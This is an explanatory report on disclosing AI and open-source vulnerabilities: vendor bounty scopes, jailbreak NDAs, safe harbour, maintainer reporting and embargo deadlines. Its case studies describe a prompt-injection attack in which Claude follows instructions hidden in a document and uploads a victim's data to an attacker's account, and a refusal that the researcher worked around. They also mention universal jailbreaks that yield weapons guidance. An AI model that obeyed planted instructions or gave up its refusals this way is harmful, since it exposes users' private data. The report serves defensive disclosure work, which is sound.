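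OpenAI had rewarded six reports through its Safety Bug Bounty when the forum poster checked in 2026, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The poster thought this was most likely because OpenAI's products were already fairly robust. But OpenAI did not publish which reports it had rejected or why, so outsiders could not rule out that it was grading reports too strictly.

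### Anthropic

Anthropic divides reports among more channels than the other companies. Its public bug bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The bounty's rules of 7 May 2026 exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks researchers to email to a model safety address with enough detail to replicate the problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different address for the same kind of report, so a careful finder would write to both.

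The same rules explain whether a few behaviours are by design, so a finder can check them before doing any work. For example, one of Claude Code's modes lets the agent edit every file in the working folder without asking, and other software may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible and does not count this as a vulnerability. It also warns that it is reworking the permission prompt for commands and will probably close reports of ways around the prompt as duplicates if the new version will fix them.

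Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. If Anthropic says a behaviour is intended and will not change the product, the finder can still argue that the documentation should tell users about the risk.

Two more Anthropic programmes deal with jailbreaks. One pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats, but only to participants Anthropic has accepted. The other accepts cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 from anyone but pays nothing. Anthropic announced it when it restored that model after a US government suspension. Anthropic excludes techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt because it does not consider them cybersecurity risks.

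### Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

Microsoft applies the same bug bar under which it declined John Russell's Copilot reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list only OpenAI and Anthropic, not Microsoft, as leading vendors with a concrete way to report jailbreaks.

Meta and SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, exclude jailbreaks and model content from their vulnerability programmes. Both programmes focus on traditional security problems, such as getting into other users' accounts. SpaceXAI directs model issues to a safety email address.

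In summer 2026, the non-profit Future of Life Institute graded AI companies on risk assessment, giving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Those grades cover much more than reporting channels, so they are weak evidence of how any company would treat a particular report.

| Channel | What the vendor accepts | What it excludes or sends elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that harm another user or steal data or model parameters | Jailbreaks, direct prompt injection and alignment issues, which go to in-product feedback |
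| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Conventional vulnerabilities in its products | Safety and abuse issues, which staff can pass to the safety programme |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks and general content-policy bypasses |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program (by application) | Universal jailbreaks that pass a set biological test | Everything else |
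| Anthropic bug bounty | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which go to an email address |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (by application) | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | Technical vulnerabilities, which go to the security channel |
| Anthropic programme for Fable 5 | Cyber jailbreaks of that model | System prompt extraction and other non-cyber techniques |
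| Microsoft | Behaviour that crosses a boundary in its bug bar | Effects limited to the user's own session |
| Meta | Traditional security vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks and model content |
| SpaceXAI | Traditional security vulnerabilities | Model issues, which go to an email address |

### The Claude Files API case

Scope rules like these work only if someone reads the report correctly. In October 2025, Anthropic rejected a serious finding because a triager put it in the wrong category.

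The finder was Johann Rehberger, whose earlier report had led Microsoft to block leaks through images. Claude had recently become able to make network requests from the sandbox where it runs code. The default setting, "Package managers only", let Claude contact a short list of approved sites, mostly sites where programmers download software. The list also included Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access Claude.

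Rehberger realised that a sandbox able to contact Anthropic could contact any Anthropic customer's account. An attacker could hide instructions in a document and wait for the victim to ask Claude to analyse it. Claude would then collect private data and upload it to the attacker's account. In the demonstration, it uploaded the victim's last conversation. A single file could carry up to 30 megabytes, according to *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger's Embrace The Red post about the attack. The attack worked the first time, but Claude then kept refusing until Rehberger found a workaround.

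Rehberger reported this on 25 October through HackerOne, the platform that hosts Anthropic's bounties. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, saying that the issue was explicitly out of scope under its policy and was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed and published the finding, but withheld the exact text that would reproduce it. In an update on 30 October, he wrote that Anthropic had confirmed that vulnerabilities of this kind were in scope and had attributed the mistaken closure to a problem in its process. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that the correction came after he published.

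The finding does well on three of the four questions that separate a vulnerability from a design choice. From the setting's name, users could reasonably assume that it set a boundary their files would not cross. The attacker gained a stranger's private data. Rehberger also proposed a specific change, letting the sandbox communicate only with the account of the logged-in user. The finding is weaker on documentation, because Anthropic had warned users that others could trick Claude into sending data to third parties. Anthropic advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected, which is a lot to ask of someone who has requested a summary.

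A triager who sorts reports by technique could easily make this mistake. Anthropic's disclosure policy excluded adversarial testing of its models and "content issues with model prompts and responses", and this attack did begin with text that a model read. But it put one customer's data in another customer's account, which any security team would recognise as its responsibility. As Rehberger put it, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." That is a good rule for deciding who should read a report, although companies also use "safety" for deliberate misuse, as in their biological-risk programmes.

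OpenAI and Google would each have had an obvious place to report the finding. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty explicitly lists data theft through planted text, and its staff can move a report between teams. At Google, a single panel compares the rewards for abuse and for security and pays the higher one, so the finder doesn't have to pick the right category.

One case is not enough to tell how often first classifications are wrong, and vendors' own records will not be enough to tell soon either. Google will automatically publish, at least 30 days after the fix, reports submitted from 1 December 2026 if they earned $10,000 or more, so readers will not learn which reports it declined.

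The case gives a finder reason to look at how a rejection was made. An hour is long enough to compare a report with a list of exclusions, but probably not to reproduce an attack that its finder had struggled to repeat. Anthropic's reply to Rehberger pointed to a policy page, while Microsoft told Russell which criteria the Copilot behaviours had failed to meet. A finder should give more weight to a rejection that addresses the specific finding. It is unclear how much the publicity mattered. Anthropic corrected itself within days of the post, but it might have done the same if Rehberger had only appealed.

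### An unanswered report to SpaceXAI

Also in October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The report contained screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. By August 2026 Barton-Cooper had received only an automated reply.

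This is Barton-Cooper's own account, in an article arguing for reform, and a company can fix a problem without answering the person who reported it. But Barton-Cooper had used the address SpaceXAI names for such issues and sent evidence that a safety team could assess in minutes. Without a reply, Barton-Cooper could not tell whether the danger remained, or whether even a general public warning would be safe.

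Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may encourage vendors to stay silent. A written record that a company knew about a danger could later help someone who sues it for negligence. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting AI developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated. This shows that vendors think about liability, but not why SpaceXAI failed to answer. Having too few staff to answer reports would explain the silence equally well.

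The case also complicates their claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that gives help with weapons. SpaceXAI and Anthropic both publish email addresses for reporting jailbreaks. But an address is of limited use if the company does not say who reads the emails, how soon they will reply or how they will judge severity. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of potential vulnerabilities within three business days, but it is unclear whether that covers jailbreaks sent by email.

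### What a finder gives up in the private programmes

Unlike these inboxes, the private programmes have a team that expects jailbreaks and a budget to pay for them. In return, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what they may tell anyone else.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) allows participants to say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They may not disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's express consent, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. They also may not disclose the test questions or details of the safeguards. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish whatever they submit.

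OpenAI's terms are similar. The NDA for its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, covered every prompt, model output, finding and communication. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made the programme private and ongoing, doubled the reward to $50,000 and kept the NDA.

Both companies also decide what a jailbreak is worth. Anthropic grades submissions on a sliding scale using an internal rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that vendors have a reason to grade low because they like to say that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the large developers before release. He says that even in this work, companies listen but dispute severity and set their own timetable for fixes.

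The agreements are particularly awkward for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. For ordinary vulnerabilities, Anthropic asks researchers to report separately to every affected company and promises never to restrict such reports. Its biological-risk programme includes no such promise, and neither does the text of OpenAI's agreement that the two authors quote. The authors describe a researcher's right to tell a second vendor as legally ambiguous. A researcher who suspects that a jailbreak works elsewhere should settle the question in writing before signing, or tell the other vendors first.

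Vendors have a serious case for secrecy. A working jailbreak is useful to anyone who copies it, and a company may need weeks to block it. Terrorist groups are likely users, since Boko Haram is reportedly training members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks. Secrecy can still matter after a fix, because the old jailbreak may work on another company's model or suggest a variant that gets past the fix. The test questions are also sensitive because they show which biological information a company considers most dangerous.

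These reasons justify keeping prompts, harmful outputs and test questions private, perhaps permanently, but not forbidding a researcher to say, a year after a fix, that a universal jailbreak existed and how long the vendor took to block it. Policymakers and customers could use that information, and nobody can build a weapon from it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that follow roughly this distinction, letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and tell governments and other affected vendors at once. They also want vendors to publish their grading rubrics and to let an independent expert hear appeals.

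Anthropic already works this way in one area. Its Fable 5 programme requires no NDA, and researchers may tell other vendors about the same jailbreak and publish once they have agreed the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's intervention. The subject matter could also explain some of it, because defenders can often patch the software that a cyber jailbreak helps to attack, but there is no equivalent fix to protect people from a biological weapon. This would explain stricter rules on biological prompts and outputs, but it gives no reason to stop researchers from saying that a jailbreak was found and fixed.

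Secrecy rules that researchers find unreasonable can also fail to keep findings secret, because some researchers may refuse to join a program that imposes them. After OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, one user of the forum Hacker News wrote that the work was of great interest but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Many jailbreakers post their methods on X. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market.

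### Safe harbour

Researchers who don't join the private programmes remain free to speak but may lack permission to test. Looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a vendor's usage policy, and the vendor can respond by closing the account or, in principle, by suing. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to do either if the researcher tests in good faith under stated rules.

In the 2024 proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to legal and technical protection for good-faith research into safety, security and trustworthiness. Technical protection meant that companies would not suspend researchers' accounts for doing this research. Without it, a researcher could be safe from a lawsuit but still lose access to the system under study. They also suggested that independent parties, such as universities, could help decide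 who counts as a good-faith researcher, so that vendors would not choose who evaluates them.

A larger group led by Longpre extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They asked vendors to open disclosure programmes for flaws of every kind and give safe harbour to the people who report them. In return, researchers would follow rules of engagement and submit standardised reports. The wider scope matters for findings about intended behaviour, because a safe harbour limited to "vulnerabilities" may not protect someone if the vendor doesn't classify their finding as one.

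Anthropic and OpenAI both offer safe harbour for security research. Anthropic promises to take no legal action over good-faith work that follows its bug bounty rules, but it decides what counts as good faith, and the promise does not mention account suspensions. The promise covers researching and disclosing "vulnerabilities", and the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic does ask for jailbreak reports and would embarrass itself by suing someone for sending one, but that request protects researchers less than a promise not to sue would.

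OpenAI's rules were clearer in July 2024, when they expressly extended safe harbour to research on model issues, even though its bounty platform did not accept reports of them. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty follows the security programme's rules with some additions, so research within its scope should have similar protection. Jailbreaks are out of scope there, so a researcher testing them should check that the current rules still include the 2024 promise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe harbour may not clearly apply at vendors that exclude jailbreaks altogether.

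The clearest permission to test jailbreaks comes with the strictest confidentiality terms. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a version of its latest model for authorised testing, but they must first sign its non-disclosure agreement.

### What US law adds

US law gives a researcher some protection even if the vendor has promised none, but much of it was written with conventional security research in mind. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation, and both companies and prosecutors can bring cases under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who may use a system does not break one part of the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. This helps a researcher who breaks a usage policy while prompting a model from their own account. The Court did not decide whether a contractual ban alone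 can ever make access unauthorised.

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It defines such research as testing for security flaws or vulnerabilities, so it is less certain to cover studies of bias or harmful advice.

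Copyright law has a similar gap. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works but exempts good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to add an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that researchers' main obstacles were the companies' terms and their control over accounts, which an exemption would not change. The next regular round of exemptions is due in 2027.

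The vendor's promise is the most important protection for a researcher who tests a hosted model through an ordinary account. The researcher should save a dated copy of it before starting because Anthropic, for example, can change its policy at any time but applies the version in force when the researcher disclosed the vulnerability.

### After a rejection

A finder whose report comes back as "out of scope" or "by design" should first ask for the reason in writing, including which rule the triager applied and whether the company disputes the facts, the severity or only the category. If the vendor intends the behaviour, it can say so and point to its documentation. If it has only decided that the report belongs to another team, the finder can ask which one. Quoting the vendor's reason in any later public account makes that account fairer and harder to dismiss.

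The next step is to rewrite the report around its effect. A triager may stop reading at "Claude obeys instructions hidden in a document", because that is a known weakness of language models. A better description of the same finding is "Under the default network setting, a stranger's document can send a customer's files to another customer's account", which identifies the victim and the boundary crossed. The new version should also include the success rate over a stated number of attempts and at least one specific change that would help. The finder should not exaggerate the effect to fit a security programme. If the behaviour affects only the tester, as with most of Russell's Copilot findings, the honest course is to request an improvement or use the safety channel.

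The finder can then appeal in the original ticket, and should ask for a reviewer who has not seen the report. At OpenAI, the finder can also ask staff to consider the report under the other bounty. At Anthropic, the finder can write to the contact address for bug bounty policy questions to ask whether a closed report was really out of scope. If the vendor still will not change the product, a request for clearer documentation may succeed, and at Anthropic it may earn the $100.

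If the appeal fails, the finder can give notice that they intend to publish. The notice should include a date and say what the publication will leave out, such as working prompts. For example, the finder could write, "I plan to publish on 12 January, without the prompt." The notice should not offer silence in exchange for money or a fix, and threatening to publish unless the vendor pays is extortion. Anthropic forbids researchers to make payment a condition of disclosure, and withdraws safe harbour if a report involves threats.

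The notice should also ask for the vendor's agreement to publication. Google asks only for reasonable warning, but Anthropic asks researchers to say nothing to third parties or the public until it has confirmed in writing that they may. It sets no deadline for that confirmation, though it does set one when it reports vulnerabilities to other companies. From January 2027 it will publish serious ones after 30 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. A finder can cite that practice when proposing a publication date. A finder who publishes without confirmation may lose Anthropic's safe harbour, even if Anthropic has already closed the report as out of scope, so it is worth asking whether the rule still applies to a closed report.

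## How is reporting to a package maintainer different?

Many AI agents rely on packages that no vendor's bug bounty covers. The maintainer may be a company, a foundation or one volunteer. The finder has to identify the maintainer before reporting anything, which can be hard because developers copy this kind of code freely.

### Finding who controls the code

The code at fault is usually in the vendor's own repository (the online store of a project's code and history), a community package unconnected to the vendor, a fork (someone's separate copy of a project), or an archived repository (one the owner has made read-only).

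The finder should start by identifying the exact package and version on their own machine. The registry that distributes the package, such as npm, normally lists the publisher and links to the repository. The repository page shows whether it is a fork and whether the owner has archived it. Vlad Korsunsky, chief technology officer of the security company Tenable, suggests in IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* also looking for recent changes, regular releases and quick responses to security reports. If the package is a fork, the original may contain the same fault, and its maintainer needs the report too.

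Packages with similar names are easy to confuse. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp package* (2026) describes a flaw in a community package that connects agents to SQLite, a widely used database program. In 2025, researchers found the same type of flaw in a separate SQLite server published by Anthropic. The two have different owners, so a report sent to the wrong one would reach somebody who couldn't fix it.

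Even the right owner may have stopped maintaining the code. On 11 June 2025, the security company Trend Micro privately told Anthropic about the flaw in its SQLite server. The server pasted outside text into database commands, so a stranger could add their own commands. Programmers have known about this mistake, called SQL injection, for decades, and it has a standard fix. But Anthropic had archived the repository 13 days earlier. According to Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, Anthropic replied that the server was an archived demonstration and the finding was out of scope. It planned no patch, although people had by then forked the code more than 5,000 times.

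Anthropic never claimed to have intended this behaviour. An attacker gains a lot from it, because an agent may later read the planted text as trusted data and act on it. A specific change would remove the vulnerability, but nobody has agreed to make it. Anthropic had some defence, since it had labelled the server a reference implementation unsuitable for production, and no company can maintain every demonstration forever. Still, developers are likely to copy an example published by the company behind the protocol, and a final corrected release would probably have taken little work.

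Trend Micro therefore published a checklist to help people who held copies recognise the affected code and repair it themselves. It also warned that many of the forks were probably in production, but it did not measure this, and many GitHub forks are never run. A finder in this position could write privately to the owners of the most active forks before publishing, since those owners can protect the most users.

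On 1 April 2025, Datadog's researchers told Anthropic about a flaw in a related server for Postgres, another database program, and supplied a patch. Eight days later they gave the same patch to Zed Industries, which maintained a public fork, and Zed released a fixed version that day. On 29 May Anthropic fixed the code in its repository and archived the repository, but it did not release the fix to npm. In August, Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reported 21,000 weekly downloads of the unfixed package. Finders should therefore check that the version users install has been fixed before they treat a problem as solved.

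By contrast, Anthropic had kept its Git server in service and fixed several flaws in it in a December 2025 release, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*. For the other two servers, the decision to archive them mattered more than how hard the flaw was to repair.

Some abandoned packages may now get a new maintainer. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, launched Akrites, a shared response team backed by companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The team promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer. Some developers feared that it would also take over projects that were slow to fix problems. David Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied on the oss-security mailing list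 that the role applies only to packages nobody is maintaining. An archived demonstration server may not count as critical, so the finder might still have to rely on forks and a public warning.

### A report, step by step

If the package has an active maintainer, the finder should first look for a security policy, usually a file called SECURITY.md in the repository. A good policy explains how to report, which versions still get fixes and how soon to expect a reply, and it may list behaviour that the maintainer considers intended. If there is no policy, the finder can check whether the project has turned on GitHub's private vulnerability reporting, or email the maintainer to ask for a private channel. Opening a public issue would disclose the finding to everyone at once.

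On GitHub, a private report creates a draft advisory that only the maintainers and people they invite can read. The report is most useful when it answers the questions the maintainer will have to settle anyway. The PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language, lists these in *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) as what the weakness is, who can trigger it and from where, what an attacker could achieve, and which versions have it. The form has no embargo field, so the finder and the maintainer need to agree on a date in the conversation.

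The report should include a minimal reproduction, the smallest example that makes the fault appear. The PHP Foundation tells maintainers never to run a stranger's example directly on their own machines, which hold the passwords and keys they use to publish the package. An attacker who stole those could reach everyone who installs it. The finder can make the maintainer's work safer by sending a short, readable example that does no damage and needs no internet access. Many maintainers accept a report only once they have a test that fails because of the fault, so a ready-made test is often more useful than a dramatic demonstration. If the fault appears when a program calls the package directly, the finder should leave the language model out of the example. The maintainer then needs no paid account with an AI company and gets the same result each time.

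A maintainer may reply that the package works as designed. The PHP Foundation considers this a legitimate answer if an attacker would first need access that the project's documented security model already treats as trusted. It asks the maintainer to explain the reasoning, and offers its own security team as a neutral second opinion if the finder disagrees. AI vendors' bounty programs generally offer no such outside review. The foundation's offer covers only PHP, and in other communities the finder may have to persuade the maintainer directly.

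Finders disagree about whether to send a patch. Lucas Holt argued on the oss-security list that anyone who goes public should at least use their AI tools to provide one. Brian May (2026) replied that simple patches that look good can hide serious security problems, citing a faulty change the Debian project made to OpenSSL, a cryptography library, in 2006. Recent tests support May's caution. Pixee's *The Sandbox Leaked and the Human Waved It Through* reports that researchers at 1Password used two leading models to generate 6,080 patches for six vulnerabilities. Only 26 per cent were clean, and about half left at least one way to exploit the vulnerability. Six vulnerabilities is a small sample, but a finder who sends a model's patch should label it as AI-generated, state which tests it passed and let the maintainer discard it.

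The maintainer then prepares the fix in a temporary private fork and can invite the finder to check it. The PHP Foundation advises maintainers to write the test before the fix and to search the project for the same mistake elsewhere, because an advisory prompts others to look for it too.

The maintainer can request a CVE number through GitHub, which assigns them for many open-source projects. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said that getting one used to take two or three days and now takes three or four weeks (Simon Willison, August 2026). The PHP Foundation advises maintainers never to hold back a fix or an advisory while they wait for the number.

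The last step is to tell downstream users, meaning everyone whose software includes the package. On the chosen day, the maintainer merges the fix, releases the new version and then publishes the advisory, ideally within minutes or hours. Many developers will hear about the problem only from automated tools that check advisories, so they won't hear about it if the maintainer releases a fix without one. PHP's installation tool, Composer, by default refuses to select versions listed as vulnerable. This protects people who never read advisories, but a mistake in an advisory can also block safe versions. In April 2026, GitHub broadened the version ranges in an advisory for PHPUnit, a testing tool, and overnight developers could no longer install older versions, including a series without the flaw.

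### How this differs from a vendor report

A maintainer usually pays no bounty and asks for no non-disclosure agreement, so the finder is freer to speak than a participant in a private jailbreak programme, but is asking for unpaid work. A vague report that takes a company's triager ten minutes may take a volunteer an evening. The PHP Foundation's suggested first reply includes "I maintain this project in my spare time", and the foundation tells maintainers that they don't owe anyone heroic efforts.

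The finder can also download a package and test it on their own machine. No vendor can close their account for doing so or change the software during the test, so safe harbour matters much less than it does for hosted models. The finder can name the exact version tested, and anyone can repeat the test later. Testing other people's running copies still requires their owners' permission.

But users have to install the fix themselves, and many are slow to do it. The median time that organisations take to patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that 73 per cent of PHP installations were running unsupported versions when researchers disclosed critical flaws in October 2026. Their users had to move to a newer series to get the official fix.

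Attackers can read a fix as soon as a maintainer commits it to a public repository. The PHP Foundation warns that a commit with a title such as "fix SQL injection in login handler" discloses the vulnerability. For example, when Snyk published its entry on the sqlite-mcp package, the maintainer had added a fix to the public code but had not released it, so attackers could study the fix before users could easily install it.

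Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helps maintain the OCaml programming language. According to Willison, attackers probed his website for a flaw about ten minutes after developers shared the patch for discussion. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Madhavapeddy also found that AI agents could locate the exploit from a rough description. A finder should therefore avoid even vague hints in public until the fixed version is available.

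### What the laboratories promise when they are the finders

AI companies now send maintainers large numbers of reports that their models helped produce. The companies are then in the position of outside researchers, and the terms they set for themselves are a useful standard for others.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new terms for vulnerabilities that the company reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to publish 30 days after reporting a critical or high-severity vulnerability and 45 days after reporting any other, or when a patch appears, if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (22 September 2025) sets no fixed dates.

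| | Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI, September 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 90 days | 30 days | No fixed deadline |
| Other vulnerabilities | 90 days | 45 days | No fixed deadline |
| Attackers already exploiting it | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent |
| Maintainer does not reply | Coordinator after 30 days | Coordinator after 15 days | May tell third parties or the public |
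| Full technical details after a patch | Usually 45 days later | Usually 30 days later | No set period |

Anthropic also promises that a human researcher will generally have confirmed each finding it reports, and that it will label findings that came from AI. It will include a candidate patch where it has one, and will try to agree a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the policy excludes findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's OSS Scanner.

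When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic will usually accept the maintainer's view, so a maintainer who rates a finding medium instead of high gains 15 days. If there is credible evidence that attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, the seven-day target applies whatever the rating. Anthropic sets no separate rule for a maintainer who replies that the behaviour is intended. If such a maintainer declines to act, the ordinary deadline would presumably still apply, and the finding would become public without a fix.

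OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's explicit consent, and a security engineer reviews every report before it goes out. But OpenAI may publish without consent if it decides that the maintainer is unreachable, is unlikely to take appropriate action or has not worked on the problem with "appropriate diligence". A maintainer who receives a report from Anthropic knows roughly when the public will hear about the problem, while one who receives a report from OpenAI may get much longer but cannot plan around a date.

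In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a fuller process for critical flaws that reach many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the bug and build a fix, and use frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Some affected organisations get early notice, so that a hosting company, for example, can test a mitigation.
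3. The responders bring in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help people install the patch.

Maintainers make the final decision on who is told early. OpenAI suggests weighing whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret. OpenAI is still asking for views on how long the private period should last and how to fix old versions that no longer receive updates.

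OpenAI based the process on the handling of the PHP flaws. In July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools at the PHP Foundation's request, and it found an exploitable vulnerability on 11 August. The fix took about two months because it required major changes to PHP's engine. The coalition planned to release the fix on 22 October but released it a day early after details leaked, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*.

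The security company Wiz found the problem independently. According to its timeline, quoted by Willison (2026), it reported the problem to PHP on 24 August, received an acknowledgement on 21 September and saw patches on 21 October. Under Anthropic's new targets, the case would have gone to a coordinator after 15 days. Publication would have been due on 23 September, or on 7 October with the standard extension, both before the patches. Anthropic reserves the right to extend a deadline for an exceptionally complex repair, and this would have been an obvious case for doing so. PHP is also better staffed than many projects, with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

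### The number of reports

As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, about 12 per cent of those disclosed. In June there were 1,596 reports in 281 projects and 97 patches, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Patches grew proportionally faster than reports, but reported vulnerabilities without a known patch still rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

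These numbers need some care because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may not know about every patch. Outside security firms hired by Anthropic confirmed 94 per cent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without that check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Anthropic also counts a finding as valid when the maintainer will probably never fix it, for example because it falls outside the project's threat model. Some of the unpatched vulnerabilities are therefore accepted risks that maintainers would not fix even with more time.

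Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck criticised Anthropic's earlier record in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. About three weeks after Anthropic began publishing the ledger of its findings, he found ten that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. In several cases a maintainer seemed to have released a patch before Anthropic sent its report, which suggests that somebody else had found the bug first. The ledger has since grown from about 1,600 entries to 7,349. In November 2026 Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious bugs that were already overdue, a sign that even a 90-day limit had been hard to apply at this scale.

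Package maintainers receive reports from many senders besides Anthropic. Craig-Wood said that rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three quarters of the new ones contained something worth examining, so the maintainer could not ignore them.

### Why embargoes are getting shorter

Like Anthropic, Google Project Zero is cutting its deadlines. It has dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow after a fix and now publishes 90 days after each report. It will cut that to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Unlike Anthropic, it gives every vulnerability the same deadline, arguing that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find one. Even if that is true, severity affects how much damage they can do, and Anthropic's longer limit for less severe bugs gives a small team a reason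 to fix the worst ones first.

Both companies rely mainly on the risk that someone else will find the same bug. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic argues that a long embargo made sense when a vulnerability could stay private for months, but that a bug one model can find is now increasingly likely to be found by another. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. In another case, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but third parties who had found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. That case supports the claim about rediscovery, but it also shows that a very short embargo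 can fail.

Attackers have also become faster at turning a patch into an exploit. Anand compared the code of React, a popular web framework, before and after a security update and built a working attack in 30 minutes with a language model's help. Anand has more than a decade of experience, and a beginner might need longer. But even experienced engineers used to need days. Anthropic's security team reported that the company's Mythos Preview model turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

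This second kind of evidence concerns what happens after a fix is released, and shortening the private period before the fix does not help with that. The evidence supports installing fixes faster and waiting to publish technical details, so Anthropic's usual 30-day wait after a patch is worth keeping. That wait offers limited protection, though, if attackers can work out the details from the patch itself.

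Measurements of real attacks are less alarming than these examples. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the median time from a CVE's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number of vulnerabilities exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, even though researchers published far more vulnerabilities. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, roughly the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. Garrity cautions that evidence of exploitation often appears late, and these figures stop in June, months before attackers began using the PHP flaws.

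Maintainers have responded in different ways. Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for several open-source projects, was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any bug discovered with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for such bugs. Stanley also worried that AI companies might train on what people type, so a maintainer who drafted a fix with a chatbot could reveal it to other users. In a reply quoting this message, Jeffrey Walton (2026) pointed to Anthropic's advice to let models sort and deduplicate reports, but warned that a project doing this needs very thorough tests.

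Others object to the deadlines themselves. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". The PHP Foundation tells maintainers that they decide the timeline, which conflicts with a finder's fixed date. A deadline can make a well-staffed company prioritize a repair, but a volunteer with 40 reports may have no time for it. The Atlantic Council argues that efforts to secure open-source software will probably fail if they find and report flaws but ignore whether projects can respond.

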